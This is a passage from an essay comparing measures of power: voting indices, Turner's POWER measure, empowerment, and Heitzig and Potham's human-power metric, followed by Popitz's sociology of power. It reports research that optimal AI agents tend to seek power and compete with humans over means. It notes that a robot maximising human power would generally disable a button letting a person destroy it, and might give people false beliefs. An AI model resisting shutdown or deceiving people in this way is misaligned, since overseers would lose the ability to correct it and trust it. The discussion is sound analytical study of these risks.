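One person's gain in power-to is therefore not another's loss by definition, but people may still often gain it at others' expense. Two farmers who learn to irrigate their land can both grow more wheat if the river carries enough water for both. In a dry year, the farmer upstream may leave the other with less water than she had before either of them irrigated.

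## Measures of power, and when their total is fixed

When her neighbour bought a tractor, the farmer's share of power fell, but her capacity stayed the same. Formal measures of power can give conflicting results in much the same way. Some always add up to the same total, so one person can score higher only if someone else scores lower. Others have totals that can rise or fall.

### Three voters

Suppose the three members of a committee vote yes or no on a motion. Under majority rule the motion needs two votes, and under unanimity it needs all three. One measure of a member's power, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, is the probability that she is decisive, meaning that the result would change if she changed her vote. It is named after the geneticist Lionel Penrose and the lawyer John Banzhaf. Assume that the four ways the other two members can vote are equally likely. Under majority rule she is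 decisive when they split, which happens in two of the four cases, so the probability is 1/2. Under unanimity she is decisive only when both vote yes, so the probability is 1/4.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. It assumes that members come out in support of the motion one at a time, in random order. A member's index is the probability of being pivotal, which means being the one whose support gives the motion enough votes. The pivotal member is always the second to join under majority rule and the third under unanimity. Each member comes second in two of the six possible orders and third in two, so each has an index of 1/3 under both rules.

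If the committee switches from unanimity to majority rule, every member's power doubles on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, and the total rises from 3/4 to 3/2. On the Shapley-Shubik index, nobody gains. That index measures each member's share of power, and the shares always add up to 1 because every ordering of the members has exactly one pivotal member. One member's index can therefore rise only if another's falls. This follows from the index's definition, so it is not evidence that voters can gain influence only at one another's expense.

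In *Mapping Power Relations*, De Luca (2025) describes both indices as ways of distributing a coalition's power among its members. This fits the Penrose-Banzhaf measure only if we divide each member's probability by the total. Each member then gets 1/3 under both rules, and the difference in influence disappears.

Each member also loses something in the switch to majority rule, and neither index measures that loss. Under unanimity, a member can always stop a motion she opposes, but under majority rule she needs at least one of the others to vote no as well, which happens three times in four. Her chance of passing a motion she likes rises from one in four to three in four. A member who mostly wants things to stay as they are, like the miller, may well prefer unanimity, even though she is less often decisive under it.

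### POWER for a single agent

Voting indices deal with people who can only join a coalition or stay out of it. De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, considers this a limitation because it leaves out what people do individually. The AI researcher Alexander Turner developed a measure for agents that can act in many ways and might want many things. It is called POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word.

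Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat the world as a set of states that an agent can move between. A goal is a reward function, R, which assigns a number to every state. For each goal, V\* is the highest total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and acts as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. The definition is then

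POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E means the average over all the goals the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent is already there and cannot change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over many steps into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, and the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so its POWER is 2/3. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4, and each further option adds less than the one before.

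An agent with no choice at all therefore scores 1/2. POWER measures how well an agent can do, which includes what Barry called luck. If a member of the committee is equally likely to want a motion passed or stopped, and getting her way is worth 1, her POWER is 3/4 under majority rule. Under unanimity it is 5/8, the average of her certainty of stopping a motion she dislikes and her one in four chance of passing one she likes. Someone with no vote would also get their way half the time, so only the part above 1/2 comes from having a vote. That part is 1/4 under majority rule and 1/8 under unanimity, half the Penrose-Banzhaf figure in each case.

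The result also depends on which goals we include in the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal we include is to be in the dead end, then the dead end gives the agent as much POWER as it could have. They answer that for most ways of weighting the goals, an agent has at least as much POWER in a state that offers all the options of another state and more.

A measure that Görlach and Motz proposed in 2024 has the same problem. It compares how a game turns out when a player has different preferences, and in voting games it reduces to the classical indices. De Luca objects that the researcher has to decide which alternative preferences to consider.

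Turner and colleagues modeled only one agent. They conjectured that agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but acknowledged they did not yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

### POWER in constant-sum games

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner took up this question under their screen names, midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. In their model, each player has a type, which determines what the player wants, and a strategy, which determines what the player does. A strategy profile, σ, lists everyone's strategies. Player i's POWER is

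POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here f is the expected reward for player i with type t and action a when the other players follow their strategies, σ₋ᵢ. The formula takes the reward from the best action for each type, then averages over the types. It measures how well a player could do if the others kept their current strategies.

A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards add up to the same number, c, for any combination of types and actions. A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Stavrianos and Turner proved that in a constant-sum game, the players' POWER sums to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if the strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium.

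The amounts that players *could* get add up to at least c, because each player could get at least what they actually get, and the amounts they actually get add up to c. The two totals are equal only if no player could get more than they actually get, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a prize of 1 if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ, so c is 1. Suppose both always play heads. The matcher gets 1, and the mismatcher could get 1 by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, although there is only one prize.

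Now suppose the matcher learns to randomise, playing heads half the time. The mismatcher then wins half the time whatever he does, so his POWER falls to 1/2. The matcher's POWER is still 1, because he still always plays heads and she could match him every time, so the total is 3/2. If he learns to randomise as well, her POWER also falls to 1/2. The total is now 1, and the players are in equilibrium.

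The matcher's POWER did not rise when she learned to play better, because the formula for a player's POWER does not include that player's own strategy. As Stavrianos wrote in reply to a reader, improving your own play has no effect on your POWER but reduces your opponents'. When the matcher improved, the mismatcher lost an opportunity that he had only because she was predictable.

Oddly, this makes total POWER highest when everyone plays badly. Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, found this hard to accept and suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner replied that it would be misleading to turn a quantity whose total varies into one whose total is fixed. This choice closely resembles the one between the two voting indices.

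A new capability differs from better play because it changes the game. Suppose the matcher gets a mirror that shows her the other coin in half the rounds. She can now win all of those rounds and half of the rest, or 3/4 of the total. In the new equilibrium her POWER is 3/4 and the mismatcher's is 1/4, so she has gained what he has lost. But if a sponsor doubles the prize in the original game, c becomes 2 and both players' POWER rises from 1/2 to 1. We can use the theorem to find the total for a given c, but not to predict whether a gain in capability will change c.

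The constant-sum condition also limits how far the theorem applies to general capability. A player's reward depends on everyone's actions but only on the player's own type. If the rewards add up to c for every combination of types, changing one player's type can't change that player's reward, because no other player's reward changes to offset it. Each player therefore has, in effect, a single goal. If we apply the condition only to combinations that can actually occur, goals can vary, but not independently. With two players, whenever one comes to want something new, the other must come to want the opposite. Money and skill are useful to people whose goals can change independently, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

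Turner first considered defining power as the ability to get your way against everyone else's best efforts. On that definition, each player in matching pennies has a power of 1/2 however they both play, because each can secure an even chance of winning by randomising. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player constant-sum game, the amounts the players can guarantee themselves add up to c, the constant sum of their payoffs, so this total is fixed whether or not they play an equilibrium.

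*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a worst-case definition of this kind for a person dealing with an adviser. The person's power is what they can guarantee themselves whatever messages the adviser sends, measured separately for each possible goal. A person has more power in one situation than in another only if they can guarantee at least as much for every goal.

### When goals agree, and when they differ

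Common-payoff games, in which all the players want exactly the same thing, are the opposite extreme from constant-sum games. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that total POWER in these games would be as high as it could be, with every player able to do as well as if they could direct everyone else. This holds if the players settle on the best joint plan, but it fails in some other equilibria. Suppose two players each win 1 if their coins match. If both always play heads, each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both play at random, they are also in equilibrium, but neither can do better than 1/2 by changing alone, so the total is only 1.

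If one of these random players settles on heads, the other's POWER rises from 1/2 to 1. The other player is now a partner who can rely on that choice, rather than an opponent who can exploit it, as when the players wanted opposite things.

Stavrianos and Turner conjectured a general principle of "power-scarcity", that a player who gains POWER tends to do so at another's expense. They expected POWER to become scarcer as players' goals diverge, from common-payoff games to constant-sum games, but their theorem covers only constant-sum games. A reader called Pattern questioned whether the idea applies outside games. A game has a fixed list of moves, whereas in life a new idea can create options that nobody had before, as the cancer cure did.

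Competition over a fixed stock of things is not always a constant-sum game either. As *zero sum is a misnomer* points out, payoffs in game theory measure what players want, not resources such as money or power. When two heirs divide the contents of a house, neither can have an object the other takes. But if one wants the piano and the other wants the books, both can get everything they care about.

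Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, used simulations to test what happens between the extremes. Two agents, a "human" and an "AI", moved around a three-by-three grid. They could pass through each other and share a cell, so there were 81 combinations of positions. Each goal assigned a random reward to every combination. The human agent first learned the best way to pursue each of its goals while the AI moved at random. Harris then froze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn its best response. For every combination, he calculated a version of POWER, which was how well each agent would do on average across many goals. He wanted to see whether positions that were good for one agent were also good for the other.

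When the agents always had the same goal, the correlation between their POWER was necessarily 1. The human agent did slightly better when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were swapped (0.914), because the AI could make better use of the centre's freedom of movement for both of them.

When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5. The human agent now did best in the centre with the AI in a corner, where the AI had the fewest options. The correlation stayed negative until the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. In a later experiment, Harris used a more complicated grid and no longer let the agents share a cell, which made the effect stronger. Harris concluded that agents whose final goals do not conflict still tend to compete over the means, and took this as evidence for instrumental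 convergence.

The design of the experiment explains much of this result. Each agent's reward depended on the positions of both agents, even when their goals were "unrelated". If the human agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, the AI's position on the first grid would have made no difference to it, since neither could block the other. People with unrelated goals are often in this situation, as when one neighbour wants to learn the violin and the other wants to grow roses. The human agent was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't adapt once the AI had learned. A correlation of −0.5 means that what is good for one agent tends to be bad for the other, but the total can still vary.

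Harris also noted that people can compete over one thing while helping each other overall. Two friends playing the video game Minecraft may both gain from building together, but if one of them mines a block of gold, the other can't mine it.

### Empowerment

POWER requires us to say what goals an agent might have. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that doesn't, and called it empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state of the world some number of steps later:

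𝔈(s) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the agent's action or series of actions, and S′ is the later state. H measures uncertainty in bits. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state without knowing what the agent did, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty left after finding out. The difference, I, measures how much the agent's actions determine what happens. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions.

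If every action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different states the agent can reach. A prisoner who can't leave his cell has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and a guest who can walk into any of eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A light switch that always works gives its user 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. If the switch does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits, and if the lamp comes on at random, it falls to zero. Luck does not add to empowerment, so an agent with no influence has zero empowerment, though it can still have a POWER of 1/2.

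In matching pennies, we can treat who wins as the later state. When both players always play heads, either could decide who wins, so each has 1 bit of power. When both randomise, neither has any influence over who wins. The table compares the totals on the three measures.

| Measure (matcher + mismatcher) | Both always play heads | Only the matcher randomises | Both randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + ½ = 1½ | ½ + ½ = 1 |
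| What each can guarantee | ½ + ½ = 1 | ½ + ½ = 1 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| Empowerment over who wins, in bits | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The rules and the prize are the same throughout, but only the amounts that players can guarantee have a fixed total. Empowerment falls to zero when both players play well, although each still wins half the time.

Turner and colleagues criticised empowerment for depending on an arbitrary number of steps. They described an environment in which its value keeps changing according to whether that number is odd or even. A more basic problem is that empowerment counts every difference an agent can make, whether or not anyone would care about it. A hospital patient who can choose among 1,024 television channels but can't call a nurse or go home has 10 bits of empowerment. If the hospital takes away the television and lets her choose between staying and going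 home, her empowerment falls to 1 bit.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved a general version of this point in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can give them great influence over things that serve none of their possible goals, even when it could instead have let them attain all of those goals.

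They also show that a person's actions can reveal what the person wants without achieving it. Suppose an electrician rewires a lift so that every button leads to the wrong floor. Anyone who knows the wiring can tell from where the lift stops which floor a passenger wanted, but passengers won't reach the floors they want until they work out the wiring. In simulations with random environments, measures of influence, revealed goals and attainable goals were correlated, but the same state scored best on the measures only about half the time.

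### Heitzig and Potham's metric

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, designed a measure of human power for AI systems to increase. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from the probability, V(g), that a person would attain a goal g if they pursued it. This takes account of the person's mistakes, habits and beliefs about what others will do. The person's power, in bits, is

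W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum is over all the goals the person might have. If a person can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining any of them, W is log₂ k, so four such goals give 2 bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to reliable options. With ζ = 2, the value used in the experiments, four goals that the person would each attain only half the time give log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

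Unlike empowerment, W can fall when someone gets more options. People make more mistakes when they choose from a long menu, and beyond a certain length their chance of attaining each goal falls faster than the number of goals rises. An assistant guided by W would stop adding options at that point, while one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible.

Heitzig and Potham combine W across people by adding up the reciprocals of the sums inside the logarithms, and they treat a higher result as worse. Suppose two neighbours each have two goals they can be sure of attaining, or 1 bit each. An AI system could take away one neighbour's choice, leaving her with 0 bits, and give the other a million attainable goals, or about 20 bits. Simply adding up W would give a rise from 2 bits to about 20, and Heitzig and Potham use reciprocals to avoid favouring such changes. Their result goes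 from ½ + ½ = 1 to just over 1, so the change counts as a loss. No gain to the second neighbour, however large, could make up for the first neighbour losing her last choice. Aggregate human power can rise or fall by this measure, but it is not an ordinary total, because it includes a judgement about whose losses matter most.

They tested the metric in a small grid in which a locked door stood between a simulated human and the human's goal. The robot did not know what the goal was and tried only to increase the human's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The human could then reach more of the grid, and no one else was there to lose power. Researchers later found, in a simulated environment called Disempower-Grid, that increasing one person's power can reduce a bystander's.

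The metric counts only human power, so it doesn't directly measure the robot's gains. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot doing research for someone might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the person it is helping. The robot would generally disable a button that let the person destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped them coordinate. In cases like these, people may be able to attain more of their goals while having less control over the robot.

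*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar metric from explicit axioms. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's capability to influence other people's power, which is a large part of power-over. The metric also captures power-with poorly. It averages a villager's chance of getting a barn over all the goals her neighbours might have. If most of those goals have nothing to do with barns, her chance comes out low, even though the village would raise one in a day if everybody wanted it. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could define a group's collective power in terms of the goals its members share, but they base their own measure on individuals.

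Sometimes there may be no good reason to reduce power to one number. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines four ways of comparing how much power an agent has in different situations, and all four leave many pairs of situations unranked. It suggests one possible remedy, which is to find the highest probability with which the agent could bring about some outcome in a given set, and average this over every set of possible outcomes. With two possible outcomes, an agent that can choose between them scores 3/4, and an agent stuck with one of them scores 1/2. This measure gives every situation a score, but it treats every set of outcomes as equally important, which someone choosing between a vote and a pension may not accept.

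Measures that take other people's behaviour as given can also miss domination. Suppose two farmhands are equally likely to attain any goal they might have. Nobody can interfere with the first. The second has an employer who could stop her doing almost anything but is easy-going. Both have the same score on Heitzig and Potham's metric. A worst-case measure gives the second a lower score, because she can guarantee herself very little if her employer turns against her. But it also lowers the score of anyone whom a neighbour could rob or a driver could run over, however unlikely that is.

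## Popitz's four forms of power

The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz (1925–2002) distinguished four forms of power in *Phenomena of Power* (Popitz 2017), the English edition of a book he published in German in 1986. The second farmhand's employer could use each of them against her. He could beat her (power of action), threaten to dismiss her (instrumental power), exploit her wish for his approval (authoritative power), or put a locked gate across the only road to town (the power of data constitution).

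### Where power comes from

Popitz was nineteen when the Nazis executed his father, a finance minister who had stayed in office under Hitler and later joined the plot against him. His elder brother died at the front a month later. Allert (2025), in *Heinrich Popitz und die Vermessung des Sozialen*, reports that Popitz hardly ever spoke about his life. Harrington notes in a review, *Heinrich Popitz, ‘Phenomena of Power’*, that Popitz's book doesn't mention these events either. After his release from a British prisoner-of-war camp, Popitz studied philosophy, wrote a thesis on the young Marx and did research among steelworkers. He then taught sociology at Basel and Freiburg.

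Popitz's book starts from three beliefs about power that he thought modern people take for granted. The first is that people make the political orders they live under and could make them differently. Popitz credits the Greek city-states with discovering this and finds the same idea in the American and French revolutions. The second is that power is everywhere, in marriages and families as much as in the state. The third is that "all exercise of power is a limitation of freedom", so power always needs a justification. This last belief is close to the idea that power has a dual nature.

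Weber defined power without specifying what it rests on, and Popitz wanted to settle that question. As Potsch (2025) summarises in *Verletzungsoffen und verletzungsmächtig*, Popitz paired four ways people are dependent with four things they can do. People can suffer injuries and inflict them. They worry about the future, so others can make them afraid or hopeful. They need standards to go by, which others can set. They cannot live without artefacts, which others can make.

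Williams, in *The philosophical anthropology of Heinrich Popitz*, sees a tension between Popitz's claim that nature does not impose power relations and his giving some support to the idea that physical and biological facts help to explain them. The two seem compatible if those facts explain why power is always possible but not who has it. For example, a whip can cut anyone's skin, but whether masters may whip their servants depends on human law.

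### Power of action

Power of action is the capacity to harm other people by acting against them. In *Power and its Logic*, a handbook by two political consultants who adopt Popitz's scheme, Meier and Blum (2019) apply the term to a lender calling in a loan, a village shunning a family, and an army burning crops. Popitz himself lists material damage and exclusion from social life alongside bodily injury, but Potsch observes that he was mostly interested in the body. Popitz reserved the word "violence" for intentional bodily injury and rejected the peace researcher Johan Galtung's broader idea of "structural violence", which includes harm done by social arrangements.

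This power works without the victim's cooperation. If the employer breaks the farmhand's arm, he harms her without getting her to do anything. Animals fight over territory in particular situations, but Popitz wrote that people can always act violently and never have to, whether or not they are angry.

Popitz agreed with Hobbes that nobody is entirely safe from this power, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Harrington explains that even the power to kill is limited, because killers may themselves be killed and cannot deter martyrs, who are willing to die.

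A state can contain its citizens' violence only if it can use violence itself. Popitz called this a vicious circle, since people need social order to contain violence and need violence to maintain social order. He thought that elections, equality before the law and the separation of powers could partly limit the state's violence.

Technology increases this power. Popitz called the idea that people become more dangerous to one another the further their weapons surpass fists, teeth and claws the "Hobbesian law". He therefore saw limits on weapons technology as the main way to limit war. But a smith who learns to make a harder ploughshare can probably make a harder sword too, so a gain in general capability may increase someone's power of action even if nobody was thinking of weapons.

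### Instrumental power

Instrumental power is the ability to steer people's behaviour by credible threats or promises. Controlling what someone will do next week requires using their concern for the future, because hurting them today doesn't determine how they will act then. Meier and Blum describe instrumental power as power over other people's fear and hope.

Anyone who makes a threat or promise divides the other person's options into compliance and non-compliance, and attaches a consequence to one of them. The other person must still be able to choose. An employer uses instrumental power if he tells the farmhand he will dismiss her for leaving, but not if he locks her in a barn, because then she cannot choose to leave.

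Someone who can do harm can gain lasting control over others by threatening them. Suppose a bandit with six bullets orders sixty villagers to bring him grain every month. A villager who refuses alone can expect to be shot. If all sixty refuse together, each has at most a one in ten chance of being shot. They might all accept that risk to be rid of him, but none can count on the others, so they all bring grain. Since the bandit hasn't used any bullets, he can make the same threat next month.

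A gunman may not need bullets, since a threat works as long as people believe it. Someone can gain power over others by bluffing, without becoming more able to harm them. Meier and Blum add that credibility usually depends on past behavior. A state that has always kept its promises of military help will find it easier to get its allies to pay for more help.

The same need for credibility limits instrumental power. People who defy a threat can force whoever made it to carry it out or lose credibility. Such tests are less common when obedience is routine. Popitz says everyday threats, such as "no parking" signs, belong to the "syntax of social interaction". Most drivers obey these signs without wondering whether anyone will enforce them.

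Threats have to be backed by punishing people who disobey, and promises by rewarding people who comply. As more people comply, threats therefore cost less to carry out and promises cost more. Suppose a landowner wants 100 tenants to clear their ditches, and punishing or rewarding a tenant costs him £10. If 95 tenants comply, a threat costs him £50 and a promise costs £950. If only 10 comply, the threat costs £900 and the promise £100.

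Popitz concluded that threats suit situations where compliance is normal, and promises suit those where it isn't. Governments threaten thieves with punishment, and paying everybody else not to steal would be absurd. But in a country where many people belong to armed militias, a government may do better to offer them money or an amnesty in return for their weapons.

Meier and Blum call these rules universally valid, which seems too strong. The number of punishments or rewards someone has to deliver depends on how many people comply *after* hearing the threat or promise, which may be very different from how many would have complied anyway. Few people would work in a cannery for nothing, so its owner has to promise wages. Most of the people he promises them to then turn up, and he has to pay them all every week. Wages are also a counterexample to Meier and Blum's claim that people use promises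 only in exceptional situations.

A refused promise can harm the one who made it too. During the Greek debt crisis, the European Union and the International Monetary Fund promised Greece loans in return for reforms. If Greece had refused, the lenders would have had to let it go bankrupt to keep to their terms, which would have damaged the wider European economy. Meier and Blum doubt that the lenders were willing to do this, and think that doubt about their willingness gave Greece room to win concessions.

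### Authoritative power

Authoritative power works on people's need for recognition and guidance, and it can change what they believe as well as what they do. Its holders need only show approval or disapproval, which Popitz called "silent means". People who rule by threats have to find out who disobeys, but an authority can leave much of this work to the people under it, who have adopted the authority's standards and judge themselves by those standards.

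Popitz thought that people need to feel socially recognised in order to accept themselves. If one person's recognition seems especially important to them, their self-esteem comes to depend on it, and they watch that person closely for any possible reaction to them. Harrington recounts Popitz's example of Wilhelm Meister, the merchant's son in Goethe's novel, who feels inferior to the effortlessly superior nobleman. Popitz did not expect such bonds to disappear in more equal societies, where people still look to one another for recognition.

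Allert experienced this kind of authority as a first-term student of Popitz's at Freiburg. He went to the professor's office hours just to tell him that he had decided to study sociology. Popitz asked whether he really wanted to. Looking back, Allert uses Popitz's theory to explain the visit as a wish for recognition from someone whose authority he was already prepared to accept.

Authority depends on the people under it. If the farmhand stops caring what her employer thinks of her, he loses his authority over her, although he can still dismiss her. Meier and Blum find a similar limit in Confucius, who held that people follow a good ruler's example without orders, but disobey a bad ruler however many orders he gives.

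### The power of data constitution

The power of data constitution is the power people exert over others by making or altering the physical things those others must live with. "Data" here has its older sense of things given, such as the facts people find in place and have to deal with. Meier and Blum call this form of power "technical power". It rests on everyone's dependence on artefacts, most of which other people have made.

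Popitz distinguished three kinds of technical action: modifying what is already there, producing something new, and using what someone has produced. For instance, people can clear a forest, build a sawmill and then saw timber in it. Any of these may change what others can do, as when a country diverts a river before it reaches its neighbour.

The thing itself has the effect, so nobody has to give an order, and the effect can outlast the person responsible. If the employer puts a locked gate across the road and then dies, the farmhand still can't get to town, though he no longer has to fear the employer's threats. But people can often climb a gate, take it down or build another road. Data constitution therefore gives less power when others can more easily alter the thing or manage without it.

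Commentators disagree about how much this form includes. Meier and Blum write mainly about physical changes. Harrington adds property and control over the means of production, and Hall (2017), in his review *Heinrich Popitz. Phenomena of Power*, includes systems of knowledge. The narrower reading keeps the four forms more distinct. A fence keeps out people who can't climb it, even if they reject the owner's claim to the land, but a title deed keeps people out only if they respect that claim or fear the courts, so it depends on authority or threats.

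### Which forms are power over people?

Each of Popitz's forms combines a capacity in one person with a vulnerability or need in others. All four are kinds of power-to. Instrumental and authoritative power also fit easily within Dahl's definition of power-over. Power of action does not, because a person can suffer an injury without doing anything, but it fits Abizadeh's broader definition, which includes getting people to undergo things.

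The forms also differ in whether they need obedience or intention, and in whether using them always disempowers the person they affect.

| Form | Must the other person obey? | Must the holder intend to affect others? | Does its use always disempower the person affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of action | No | Yes | Usually, through a loss of power-to |
| Instrumental power | Yes | Yes | Threats remove an option, but offers need not |
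| Authoritative power | Yes, willingly | No | No |
| Power of data constitution | No | No | No |

Power of action comes closest to having a dual nature. A broken arm, a burnt field or exclusion from the village leaves someone able to do less. But a slap may leave the victim's power-to almost unchanged, and an act that disempowers one person can protect another, as when a police officer overpowers a kidnapper and frees his captive.

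John's offer to the brick seller and the robber's demand for the traveller's purse were both uses of instrumental power, but only the demand took away an option. But not all promises are as harmless as John's. The amnesty for militia members is attractive only because the state threatens to punish them if they keep their weapons. To tell whether a promise disempowers someone, we need to know what would have happened to them if nobody had made it.

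In Popitz's account, authority need not involve intention, because the relation can be imaginary. A young violinist may practise for years to earn the approval of a soloist who has never heard of her. Under Abizadeh's stricter test, the soloist has elicitory power over her only if her conduct would change to match what he wanted, so he has none if she has only imagined his wishes.

Authority doesn't always disempower people, either. Popitz wrote that authority bonds can encourage self-confidence or prevent it, and that people shouldn't treat them as a scapegoat. The violinist may end up playing far better than she would have without her idol. If he instead convinces her that she has no talent, she may give up and lose an ableness, even though her fingers and ear haven't changed.

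The power of data constitution is the hardest to classify, because it is a capacity to change things that also affects people. Suppose Maria builds her footbridge to shorten her own walk to market, and other villagers start to cross the stream there too. By Dahl's formula, she seems to have power over them, because they are much more likely to take that route if she builds the bridge. Dowding would call their change of route a by-product. Abizadeh would say that she helped to cause it without "effecting" it, since it played no part in her reasons for building. Popitz would emphasize that they must now live with something she made.

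If we accept Popitz's broad notion of power over people, the tools and skills that make someone more capable will very often also give them power over others. Pansardi similarly concludes that power-to and power-over go together, but Popitz's account connects them through physical things and doesn't require anyone to change other people's incentives deliberately.

Even so, the others do not necessarily lose power. Maria's bridge gives the villagers a shorter route, and they can still walk the long way round. But a bargeman whose mast is too tall to pass under the bridge can no longer take his boat upstream. By building it, Maria has increased the villagers' power-to and reduced the bargeman's, without giving any of them an order.

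The bridge is also a reason to doubt that all exercise of power limits freedom. If building it counts as exercising power over the villagers, then some exercises of power give the people they affect more options and take none away. We could keep the belief by saying that Maria exercises power only over the bargeman, but then it would be true by definition, and we couldn't learn from it how often building something reduces anyone's freedom.

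### Criticism and later uses

Hall regards the book as a classic but thinks Popitz should have dealt more directly with the "two faces" of power. One is zero-sum coercion, which Hall associates with Nietzsche, and the other is the power people gain by cooperating, which Arendt and Parsons emphasised. Popitz's taxonomy has no obvious place for this second kind, power-with. Villagers who raise a barn in a day may exercise the power of data constitution over others through the finished barn, but their capacity to work together is not one of the four forms.

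The second half of the book discusses organisation and solidarity, but mainly as ways some people come to dominate others. It returns to the question in *Prozesse der Machtbildung* (Popitz 1976) of how a small advantage, such as possession of a ship's deck chairs, grows into lasting power. Hall's more serious complaint is that Popitz says little about the economic, political, ideological and military sources of power. We can know that a ruler governs by threats without knowing whether taxes, land or a loyal army enable him to carry them out.

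Garrett (2018), in *Heinrich Popitz and the power of violence and technical action*, supports Popitz's project but wants to correct it by reading him alongside the anticolonial thinker Frantz Fanon and the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan. Fanon analysed how colonisers used language to dehumanise the people they ruled, and Garrett thinks Popitz's account of violence lacks this analysis. The omission seems important because Popitz starts from everyone's ability to injure others, which does not explain why a society condemns some injuries and tolerates others. Potsch similarly worries that Popitz's narrow definition of violence leaves out the question of what different societies regard as violent.

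Garrett takes from McLuhan the importance of controlling the medium through which people communicate. The owner of a town's only printing press controls a physical thing that others depend on. He can also decide whose opinions people get to read, and so influence whom they come to respect. His power seems to combine data constitution with authority, and listing the two separately could make this kind of power easy to overlook.

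Harrington also finds little in the book about gender, medicine or the manipulation of consumers, and doubts that power alone can explain morality, education or friendship. But Harrington acknowledges that Popitz set out to describe the phenomena of power in social life, and Popitz did not claim that social life consists only of power.

Popitz's account of violence has had the most influence in Germany. According to Potsch, it became a central reference for the "new sociology of violence" of the 1990s, whose proponents focused more on how violence happens than on its causes. One of them, Popitz's student Trutz von Trotha, studied the German conquest of Togo and described war as a combination of power of action and data constitution. Potsch wants to extend this to the environmental effects of war, such as the flooding after a dam near Kherson in Ukraine was destroyed, and asks whether such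 long-term damage should count as violence.

*Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* (Schrape, 2025) also cites Popitz when it places artificial intelligence in a much longer history of technology and society changing together.

Meier and Blum combine the four forms with a view of politics as a "zero-sum game" that everyone has to play, but the taxonomy gives this view little support. In their example of an alliance, one state promises military protection and the others pay for it. If the protecting state keeps its promise, it has more money and its allies are harder to invade, although a hostile neighbour may have lost the ability to invade them.

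## Gaining capability by taking what others need

One person can make another less capable by using up something he needs, even if she doesn't hurt, threaten or impress him or put anything in his way. Suppose two farmers, Clara and Ned, share an aquifer that yields 10 units of water a day. Each draws 5 units, enough for five fields. Clara then buys a stronger pump and draws 8, which leaves 2 for Ned. She can water three more fields than before, and he can water three fewer.

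If she instead builds a desalination plant that makes 6 units of fresh water a day, she has 11 units and Ned still has his 5. She gains twice as much as with the pump, without taking any of his water.

Clara could also steal 3 units at night from the tank where Ned stores his share. She would have 8 units and he would have 2, just as with the pump. The theft wrongs him in a way that the pumping may not, because the water in the tank was already his. He can also respond differently, by locking the tank or going to the police. But he can water only two fields in either case.

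Bales draws similar distinctions among the ways AI systems might acquire resources. A party can steal a resource, draw on a limited stock that is easily accessible, or add to the stock, for instance by inventing a better way to mine. A new drill adds to what people have if it reaches ore nobody could reach before, but if it only empties an old seam faster, miners with older tools will find less left next year. Clara's pump, too, would have taken nothing from Ned if the 3 extra units had come from a deeper layer that neither could reach before. To classify a gain, we need to know what others could have had without it.

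The loss to others may also come late. Suppose the aquifer holds a reserve of 900 units, so Clara can draw 8 a day while Ned still draws 5. Together they draw 3 units a day more than flows in. For 300 days her gain seems to take nothing from Ned, and then the reserve runs out. Ned can buy a strong pump too, but if they then split the daily flow evenly, each is back to 5 units a day and has paid for a pump.

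### Steiner's law of conservation of liberty

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner argued in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that all gains in freedom resemble the gain from the pump. According to his "law of conservation of liberty", people can redistribute freedom but cannot change the total. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are unfree to do something if and only if another person makes it impossible for them.
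2. Every act requires particular things and places. People are free to do it only if they control these, or would control them if they tried.
3. No two people can control the same thing at the same time, so control that one person gains or loses must come from, or go to, somebody else.
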